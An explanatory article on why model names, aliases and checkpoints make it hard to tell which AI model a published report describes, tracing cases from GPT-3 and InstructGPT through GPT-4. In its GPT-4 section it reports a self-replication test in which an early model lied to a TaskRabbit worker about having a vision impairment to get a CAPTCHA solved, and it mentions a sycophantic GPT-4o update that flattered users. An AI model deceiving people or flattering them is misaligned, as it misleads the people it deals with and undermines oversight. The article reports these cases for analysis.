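# Unreleased AI models and the difficulty of knowing which model a published report describes

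## What a model name refers to

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, name them, and publish documents about what they can do and how risky they are. The model in the document is often not the one on sale, though readers will naturally assume it is. Developers train many versions of a model, test some and release few, so a published score can come from a version that nobody outside the company will ever use.

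A name such as GPT-4o may refer to one particular trained model, to a label that the company can move from one model to another, or to a product that combines a model with a good deal of other software. This ambiguity makes it harder for researchers to repeat a published result and for forecasters to work out how capable the best models were at a given date, since both need to know which model a report describes.

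### From base model to checkpoint

A model's weights distinguish it from other models. They are the numbers, typically billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, lists the weights of pretrained models, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned models as separate types. Two models with different weights are therefore different models, even if their owner gives them the same name.

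Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Pretraining is expensive, and according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), only a small number of organisations do it; others start from a base model that someone else made. A base model only continues the text it receives, so turning it into an assistant takes further training, known as post-training, and each step changes the model's weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's process. OpenAI fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

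Developers save a model's weights repeatedly during training, and each save is called a checkpoint. Most companies make very few of them public. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data and many of its checkpoints, offers the best view of how a model's versions are related. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides the base model's training into three stages: pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. Several lines of post-training then start from that base. One produces Think, for explicit reasoning, another produces Instruct, for conversation, and a line called RL-Zero goes straight to reinforcement learning without any example answers.

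*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to a model, lists published checkpoints with names like Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and DPO is direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. There are at least seven sets of weights from the same base model at the same size, so the name "Olmo 3 7B" doesn't identify any one of them.

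Commercial models probably have more complicated lineages. For its ChatGPT updates, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. Developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints to make a new one without further training. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one, so much of the small model's behaviour comes from a model with another name.

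### Snapshots, aliases and the case of "gpt-4o"

A snapshot is a checkpoint that a developer offers to users under a fixed identifier, usually a dated one. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4o* lists three: gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Programmers reach them through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. They can also request "gpt-4o" without a date. This name is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a new snapshot at any time.

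The alias "gpt-4o" first pointed to the May snapshot, then the only one available. It stayed there for eight weeks after OpenAI released the August snapshot. OpenAI switched the alias to the August snapshot on 2 October 2024, according to *Reminder* (2024), a notice on its developer forum. A program with unchanged code that requested "gpt-4o" on 1 October and again on 3 October therefore reached two different models at two different prices.

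The alias, which determines the model programmers get by default, apparently never moved to the November snapshot. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user guessed that this was because the November snapshot behaves more like the chatbot and lacks a feature that existing programs might depend on. The name GPT-4o thus covers three dated models, and the alias has pointed only to the older two.

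The person who started that thread asked when the alias had moved and was told it was about a month after the August release. It was actually nearly two months after. OpenAI's *Changelog* has entries for 1, 17 and 30 October 2024, but none for the switch.

Even people who study unversioned model names can mistake which model a name refers to. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, ran a detector over 200 open-source projects and found 72 that called a model without specifying its version. They checked 23 of these alerts by hand, and 22 were correct. Their sample repair replaces "gpt-4o" with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". This specifies the version but also changes the model, because "gpt-4o" pointed to the August snapshot at the time.

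The versions of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the consumer product, were separate from those in the API. OpenAI counted five major ChatGPT updates in the year after launch, each with new post-training. Programmers could use whichever version ChatGPT was running through another API alias, chatgpt-4o-latest. The software developer Simon Willison noted that a March 2025 update reached this alias first, and that OpenAI planned to bring the improvements to a dated model within weeks. OpenAI's list of dated GPT-4o snapshots still ends in November 2024, so the March weights seem never to have had their own fixed identifier.

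The table compares the identifiers. The shutdown dates come from OpenAI's schedule and from *Deprecation notice* (2026), a forum thread that reproduces an OpenAI email and tracks later announcements.

| Identifier | Released | Did "gpt-4o" point to it? | Scheduled shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | Until 2 October 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 August 2024 | From 2 October 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
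| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 20 November 2024 | No | 14 January 2027 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 15 August 2024 | No (a separate alias) | 17 February 2026 |

The model behind a product name can change within days. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it had not announced beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, "GPT-4o" had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again.

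OpenAI continued this practice after GPT-4o. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that changed the model's response style but not its name. The current equivalent of chatgpt-4o-latest is "chat-latest", which OpenAI updated in June, August and October 2026. Confusingly, OpenAI calls it a snapshot in the same entries where it warns that the underlying model changes regularly.

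### What surrounds the weights

Even a fixed set of weights can behave differently from one month to the next, because users of a commercial model interact with the weights through a configuration. This includes the system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation the model spends on an answer. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call the result a "credit assignment problem", because an outsider who sees a closed model perform well or badly can't tell whether the weights or something around them is responsible. The possible causes they list include web search, personalisation from a user's past chats, and the rule for choosing each next word from the probabilities the model computes.

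A model's behavior can change even when its name and weights do not. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind an identifier stay fixed, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small visible effects. Some changes of this sort are harmless, as when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing its weights. Others can affect evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had been degrading their image understanding. It advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Image benchmark results from those three days reflect the bug, but they carry the same model names as results obtained after the fix.

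Default settings can also change between versions. Reasoning effort defaulted to medium in GPT-5, none in GPT-5.1, and medium again in GPT-5.5. A comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 at default settings therefore reflects differences in both the model and the amount of reasoning.

Sometimes a configuration of a model gets its own product name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They are a single model by the rule about weights.

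For longer tasks, a model usually also runs inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that lets it use tools and work in several steps. OpenAI's Agents API, for example, runs models inside a harness that the company manages. Scaffolds can raise scores considerably, and even a simple tool helps. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to a calculator improved a model's arithmetic. A benchmark score therefore measures the combination of weights, configuration and scaffold, though most score tables name only the model.

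### Reading the parts of a name

Most model names contain a generation number. OpenAI originally used whole numbers for large jumps in scale and fractions for smaller steps, but the number alone doesn't show whether the base model is new or whether the weights have changed. The numbers also don't form a single series, since GPT-4o and o4-mini belong to different product lines.

The next part of the name is often a size tier, such as mini or nano, or Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Tiers rank models within a generation by price and capability, without indicating their actual sizes. If a request omits the tier, the provider picks one. For example, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in that family.

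The date is the most useful part of a model name, but it generally marks the model's release, not the end of its training. The first GPT-4o snapshot is dated 13 May 2024, the day it went on sale, while OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of its latest training text, as 1 October 2023. A name without a date is harder to interpret. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like another alias but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. The company describes this confusion as common.

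"Preview" mainly describes a model's terms of service. OpenAI may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, but gives at least six months' notice for a generally available one. Google's minimum for preview models is also two weeks, and it lets customers use them in finished products. Anthropic, however, gave the name Claude Mythos Preview to a model it decided not to make generally available. Google says its "stable" models "usually don't change".

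Before a model has any of these names, it may have a code name used inside the company or on a public test site. An outsider who sees the code name can guess which product the model became, but only the developer can confirm the guess.

### The documents

A technical report explains how a developer built a model and how well it performs. It is the closest of these documents to a scientific paper. The Olmo 3 report is a full example, describing the training stage by stage. The developer can finish the report only after the training it describes, but can keep working on the same model while the report is being written.

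System cards cover a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and usually appear on the day of release, but the testing has to happen earlier. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations on a candidate model before launch, so a card can describe a version weaker than the final one if training continues after these tests. OpenAI promises cards for "big new launches", so smaller updates that keep an old name are described in release notes instead. A card also doesn't imply that the model is a product. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview partly to inform the release of later models.

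"Model card" is the older term, and means a summary of one model's intended uses, performance and limits, normally published with the finished model. A system card is supposed to also cover the safeguards around the model, but people use the two terms interchangeably, as the reviewer does in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about an Anthropic document of more than 200 pages.

A developer issues risk reports periodically, rather than at each launch, to assess the dangers of all its models, including unreleased ones. Some of the models in a report may have finished training months earlier, while others are still being trained. The launch post comes last, on release day, when the product's training is over. The developer writes it to win users and tends to include the most flattering scores, which may come from tests on an earlier version or at a high reasoning effort.

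### Five mismatches

A report and a product can come apart in five ways, and a single case may involve more than one.

1. The report describes a sibling of the product, with the same base model but different post-training.
2. The report describes an earlier checkpoint, and the developer went on training before release.
3. The developer reuses one name for a different model, as OpenAI did with "gpt-4o" in October 2024.
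4. One model carries several names, such as a code name, an alias and two product names.
5. The model has no public name, and the report calls it something like "an internal model".

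## 2020 to 2022: the GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT paper

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and opened its API two weeks later. The paper covers eight models of similar design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The API offered four models, named alphabetically from smallest to largest: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. OpenAI didn't say which of the paper's eight models these were.

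In 2021, EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, worked out which GPT-3 sizes the API models were by running them on tests for which the GPT-3 paper gave the scores of all eight sizes. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity is better because it means the model gave the correct word more probability. In HellaSwag, a model chooses a sensible continuation from several options.

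| API model | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag | Closest size in the paper | Its perplexity | Its HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 9.95 | 43.4% | 350 million | 9.09 | 43.6% |
| babbage | 5.58 | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 5.44 | 54.7% |
| curie | 4.00 | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 4.00 | 67.4% |
| davinci | 2.97 | 78.1% | 175 billion | 3.00 | 78.9% |

EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive but not ironclad, because its versions of the tests differed slightly from OpenAI's and OpenAI was probably adjusting the API models all the time. OpenAI later documented sizes matching EleutherAI's guesses for davinci, curie and babbage, though apparently not for ada.

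Other researchers soon relied on the inferred sizes. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. Ada succeeded 1.0% of the time, babbage 1.1%, curie 8.7% and davinci 38.5%, and the paper concluded that only large models can use such feedback. It marks the three smaller sizes as approximate. The conclusion depends only on the order of the sizes, which nobody doubted, but a curve fitted to them would have depended heavily on EleutherAI's guess.

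### What the paper described

GPT-3 was a base model, so it didn't reliably follow instructions. OpenAI announced a remedy on 27 January 2022 and followed it in March with a preprint, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the judgements of about 40 contractors and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

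1. The model goes through supervised fine-tuning on answers that the contractors wrote, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors rank several model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model from the first step goes through reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores. The algorithm that adjusts the weights is called PPO (proximal policy optimization).

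In the third step the model learns from answers it has just written, so its training material changes as the model changes, unlike the fixed material in the first step.

The contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The API seemed to offer the paper's InstructGPT to anyone who wanted to try it.

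### What the API offered

In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models, which it had trained with RLHF, were now the API's default. In a side note at the bottom of the page, it clarified that the models on the API were "updated versions", trained on the same feedback data but with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a forthcoming publication.

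In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models had been in beta on the API for more than a year. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the earlier API versions had been trained only on demonstrations. "InstructGPT" could therefore already mean the paper's RLHF models, the old beta models, or the new default models.

OpenAI called the slightly different method FeedME. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the company's description of it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. FeedME has no PPO step. OpenAI used it for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and for the smaller text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001.

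On 28 November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, its first public GPT-3 model trained with reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls it a "true" RLHF model, unlike its predecessor. Scale AI supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, so it was in a position to know.

| Model | Public from | Base model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B, as in the paper | Apparently never | GPT-3 | Demonstrations, then RLHF |
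| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | code-davinci-002 | RLHF |

The last two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, behave differently enough that confusing them matters. Scale AI tested both on classifying 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was slightly more accurate, at 91.6% against 87.2%. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate. Its summaries were also about 65% longer.

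### "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF"

The confusion led to a public error in November 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, originally had "due to RLHF" at the end of its title. Its author, who writes as janus, had found a lot of what the post called "mode collapse", a drastic bias toward particular answers, in text-davinci-002.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, the model kept answering, in almost the same words, that there is no one answer. It often gave its next word a probability above 99%. If janus altered an answer halfway through and let the model continue, it often returned to the same ending, once word for word. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Raising the temperature,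 which controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't help much. The answers barely changed at 1.4 and quickly became nonsense at 1.9.

RLHF looked like a good explanation because reinforcement learning rewards whatever output scores highest, which may be one safe answer, while pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of real text. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had also told janus about an earlier case, in which OpenAI accidentally overtrained a model to produce positive sentiment and it ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

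Then several people whom janus considered credible said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus shortened the post's title, put a correction at the top and, by 23 November, published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post attributed the model's behavior to RLHF. janus had discussed the model's oddities with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected to the premise that OpenAI had used RLHF. In the original post's acknowledgements, janus thanked people at OpenAI, among others, for useful discussions.

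The observations were still valid, because they concern the outputs of a named API model and don't depend on how OpenAI made it, but the claim that RLHF had caused the behavior was not. The comparison with davinci was also weaker than it looked. Because davinci wasn't the base model of text-davinci-002, a difference between the two could come from the fine-tuning or from the newer base. janus did try the actual base, code-davinci-002, on at least one random-number prompt, and the numbers it produced were more evenly spread than those of text-davinci-002. This suggests that fine-tuning caused some of the narrowing.

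EleutherAI and janus both tried to infer a hidden fact about a model from its outputs. EleutherAI could compare each API model with eight models of known size, but janus had no API model known to be trained with RLHF to check the explanation against.

### Why the cause is still open

Knowing that text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME doesn't rule out RLHF as an indirect cause of its habits. Some of FeedME's training text came from other models. According to a reader's comment on janus's notice, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, said these were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. If some of them had been trained with RLHF and had the same habits, text-davinci-002 could have learned the habits from their samples. But Leike didn't specify the models, and the samples may equally have come from models that OpenAI had trained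 on demonstrations alone or with earlier rounds of FeedME.

Some researchers reserve "RLHF" for PPO against a reward model, while others use it for any training that reinforces outputs people rate highly, which adds to the confusion. FeedME is RLHF in the looser sense, so janus's original title was arguably right.

The release of text-davinci-003 made a partial test possible. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from early 2023, compares it with text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, didn't share the fixation on 97, and across four prompts the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than the fine-tuned models' answers. The post also revisits a story about a chatbot's lawyer, which text-davinci-002 had kept ending with the lawyer walking out. Plain davinci gave much the same ending in six of ten attempts, though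 at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

One possible reason is that RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. The post also argues that if RLHF samples had passed mode collapse on to text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 should show it too. This is reasonable evidence but far from decisive, because text-davinci-003 came later and can't have produced those samples.

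The first version of the post also mistakenly treated davinci as the base model of the other two, until commenters pointed out that the base was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI withdrew soon afterwards. According to the post, the replacement comparison gave a somewhat weaker result.

A commenter who had used both models for poetry disagreed with the conclusion. They found text-davinci-003 much the narrower of the two and said it kept writing greeting-card verse. Measuring the variety of the next word could miss this, because a hundred stories can all use different words and still end at a wedding. RLHF may well narrow what a model writes, but text-davinci-002 is poor evidence for it.

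### The model index and GPT-3.5

OpenAI disclosed FeedME on a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". The page matched the models in OpenAI's papers to their nearest equivalents on the API and listed the training method behind each series. OpenAI warned that the matches were approximate, and that two models made by the same method might have been trained on different data, because it generally used the best datasets available at the time.

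One later critic dates the index to October 2022, but late November is more likely, unless an earlier version went unnoticed. A commenter on janus's notice described the index as just released when it already covered text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November. In the notice itself, janus knew of nothing from OpenAI on the subject except the January side note. OpenAI has since removed the page, so readers now depend on an archived copy and on papers that quoted it.

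The index also made public the name GPT-3.5, which applied to the models built on code-davinci-002. One of these, text-davinci-002, had been on the API since 15 March, so customers had been using a GPT-3.5 model for more than eight months and calling it GPT-3.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had trained GPT-3.5 about a year earlier as a first "test run" of a new training system, which combined rebuilt software with a supercomputer designed with Microsoft's Azure. The run exposed bugs, which OpenAI fixed before training GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was thus a pilot model, at least for the training system, though OpenAI didn't say how closely its design resembled GPT-4's. OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 almost immediately, under a name that made it look like a minor update to text-davinci-001.

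This affects comparisons of the models' performance as well as the mode collapse story. Someone who compared davinci with text-davinci-002 in mid-2022, and assumed the second was an instruction-tuned version of the first, would have credited the whole improvement to post-training. Some of it presumably came from a better base model whose name nobody outside OpenAI knew.

In 2023 OpenAI released a base model called davinci-002, which replaced the original curie and davinci, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002*. In Scale AI's post, "davinci-002" is short for text-davinci-002, an unrelated model.

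### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

In a LessWrong thread from early 2025, one user accused OpenAI of lying about its research. The paper and the announcement both presented InstructGPT as the product of RLHF, and OpenAI told customers that they were using InstructGPT. The user challenged others to name one person who had understood this correctly between the January 2022 announcement and the publication of the index. The user was less sure that the accusation held for the period after the index was published.

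Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the paper's model. A careful reader could have found the side note, and individual researchers at the company cleared the matter up when asked. The user conceded that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to correct it.

The charge of lying goes too far, because the side note exists and is accurate but incomplete. It was still a poor disclosure. "Slightly different" understates the change, which was to leave out the reinforcement learning that the method is named after. The note also predates text-davinci-002 by almost seven weeks, so readers couldn't have learned from it how OpenAI trained that model. The promised publication seems to have been only a line or two in the index.

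The mistake still appeared after the correction. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, cites the InstructGPT paper for a model it calls GPT-3. It identifies that model as text-davinci-002 in a table and as text-davinci-003 in the text.

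## 2023: GPT-4 before, at and after its launch

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, with a technical report and a system card. Outside testers had been using versions of the model since August 2022, and Microsoft had been running one in its Bing search engine for five weeks without naming it. OpenAI released a new snapshot in June 2023. These versions of GPT-4 differed enough that a statement that was true of one could be false for another.

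### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has only a few lines on how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer, the usual design for language models, which OpenAI pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size, the hardware and computation used, how it assembled the data and the details of the training method. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had given the sizes of all eight models it described.

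Outsiders tried to work out GPT-4's size anyway. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated roughly 17 trillion parameters from a graph in the report that compares GPT-4's prediction error with that of smaller models. The graph was little help, because OpenAI had set GPT-4's training computation to 1 and scaled the other models' to match, which left no absolute quantity to start from. Alan D. Thompson's page on GPT-4 lists two other estimates, 1 trillion and 1.76 trillion, neither confirmed.

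### GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch

GPT-4 "finished training" in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. This must mean pretraining, because OpenAI kept fine-tuning the model during the seven months before release.

The GPT-4 System Card covers two versions of the model. GPT-4-early had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released, had further training to make it helpful and harmless. OpenAI left out the base model because the outside experts it had recruited to look for dangerous behaviour found that model hard to use. Where the card discusses "the risks of GPT-4", it often describes those of GPT-4-early.

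In one example from the GPT-4 system card, a user asked how to make a dangerous chemical with kitchen equipment. GPT-4-early gave steps and GPT-4-launch refused. But the early model wasn't always more permissive. In the technical report, an early version refused to help someone find cheap cigarettes, while a later one suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free. OpenAI picked the system card's examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they can't show how often the versions differed.

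The labels for GPT-4 versions also differ between documents. The technical report uses "Early", "March 14" and "Latest", while the system card uses "GPT-4-launch". The "March 14" and "GPT-4-launch" answers to the chemistry question are word for word the same, so those two are presumably the same model, but "Latest" has no date. OpenAI has since edited the system card, and the copy on its site mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator released months after GPT-4.

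The two documents together contain results from at least six versions:

| Test | Version of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks, such as MMLU | Base model |
| Biology olympiad semifinal | Snapshot of 16 December 2022 |
| Written exam answers | "Non-final" snapshot of 23 February 2023 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Snapshot of 1 March 2023 |
| Attacks by more than 50 outside experts | Early versions, including GPT-4-early, and precursors of GPT-4-launch |
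| Self-replication tests | Several early versions |
| OpenAI's own adversarial testing on 10 March 2023 | GPT-4-launch |

The self-replication tests are the clearest case of a safety result that came from a different model than the one released. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the TaskRabbit site to solve a CAPTCHA and, when the worker asked if it was a robot, claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating. But it couldn't fine-tune them, and it never had the final model, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

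In the overview of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of replicating itself. Much later in the card, it wrote that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could judge GPT-4-launch reliably. The overview's result came from early versions, but someone who read only that section would have thought it applied to the released product.

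### Whose exam results?

The capability scores also come from different models. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was scored by the base model, which OpenAI didn't offer to the public. For school exams with both multiple-choice and written parts, OpenAI combined answers from the March and February snapshots, so the final grade reflects neither snapshot alone.

OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because it had given the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to both the base model and the RLHF model, and the average scores were almost identical, at 73.7% and 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more. After RLHF, the chemistry score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is probably chance, since the exams are short. The averages support using one version's score as a rough guide to another's general knowledge,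 but not to its score on a particular test.

For some kinds of behaviour, results from one version of GPT-4 are no guide to another. OpenAI's measures against made-up answers raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, from 30% in an earlier version to around 60%. Post-training also made the model's confidence a much less reliable sign of whether its answers were right.

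The configuration also differed. The main column of exam results is for GPT-4 with image input, which OpenAI released only in September 2023, as GPT-4V, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). On the quantitative part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, GPT-4 scored 163 with images (roughly the 80th percentile) and 157 without (roughly the 62nd).

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

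In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper arguing that GPT-4 was a step towards a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. They asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested arranging the eggs in rows on the book and resting the laptop on top. It wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and code that drew a unicorn. When the researchers deleted the part of the code for the horn, it put the horn back.

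These tests used an early version of GPT-4. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) reports that the team had an unrestricted version for six months while working to integrate GPT-4 into Bing. The researchers stressed that OpenAI was still actively developing it, according to a news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and that Microsoft said the public system was less powerful.

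Outside experts therefore couldn't verify the paper's claims. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask it the same questions, but a worse answer would prove little, since Microsoft had already said the public model was weaker, and a good answer would only show that the public model could do it too. The critic Gary Marcus also objected in Communications of the ACM that, without the training data, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 had reasoned its way to an answer or had seen something similar before. So even access to the weights of the model described in the paper would not have settled its main claim.

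Microsoft considered its early version of GPT-4 more capable than the public one, while OpenAI wrote in the system card that the final model had improved on the early versions ARC tested. Both may be right if the companies meant different early versions or different abilities. Neither company published an identifier that would let an outsider check which early version it meant.

### Five weeks in Bing

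When Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, it said only that the chatbot used Microsoft's "Prometheus" model and a next-generation model from OpenAI, according to Neowin. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that anyone who had used the preview in the last five weeks had used "an early version" of GPT-4, which GeekWire described as largely assumed. A forum copy of Microsoft's announcement, *Confirmed*, has "six weeks", but five fits the preview's opening on 7 February.

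Reviewers had spent those weeks writing about a chatbot that sometimes argued with its users, unaware that they were publishing some of the first independent evidence about GPT-4. The evidence was imperfect because Microsoft had customised the model for search, which could have caused some of the behaviour. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lokmat Times (2023) summarised.

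Microsoft had tested GPT-4 even earlier, on Bing users in India in 2022, without the approval of the safety committee it shared with OpenAI, according to a book by the journalist Keach Hagey that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, but confirmed that they had after the New Yorker published an investigation, Madhyamam reports.

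### March against June

OpenAI offered a second GPT-4 snapshot in June 2023 and kept the March one available, which gave outsiders a chance to compare the two. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, did so for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Despite the title, they tested API snapshots and not the ChatGPT app. They used the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, so randomness should explain little of the difference. The first version of the paper, from July, had four tasks. These figures are from the October revision, which has eight:

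| Task | What the score measures | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion surveys | Direct answers | 97.6% | 23.4% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
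| Questions needing several facts, in a scaffold | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Writing code | Code that runs as given | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

The press focused mostly on the prime-number result. The drop appeared even larger in July, when Paolo Confino (2023) reported it in Fortune under a headline about ChatGPT's accuracy falling from 98% to 2% on a simple maths problem. GPT-3.5, which also powered ChatGPT, had improved on the same problem.

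The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that people had misread the paper. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they distinguish a model's capabilities, which it mostly acquires in pretraining, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. In the code task, a simple example, the June model had started adding other text around its code, which then wouldn't run as given. In July, Chen and colleagues hadn't tested whether the code itself was correct.

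The prime-number test had a worse problem, because all 500 numbers in the first version were prime. A model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor ran the models on 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 also called nearly all of these prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. They interpreted this to mean that neither model could do the task and that fine-tuning had only changed the default guess. The March model listed all the possible divisors and then answered without dividing by any of them.

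Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to the revised paper. Their breakdown of the answers gives these scores for GPT-4:

| Snapshot | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

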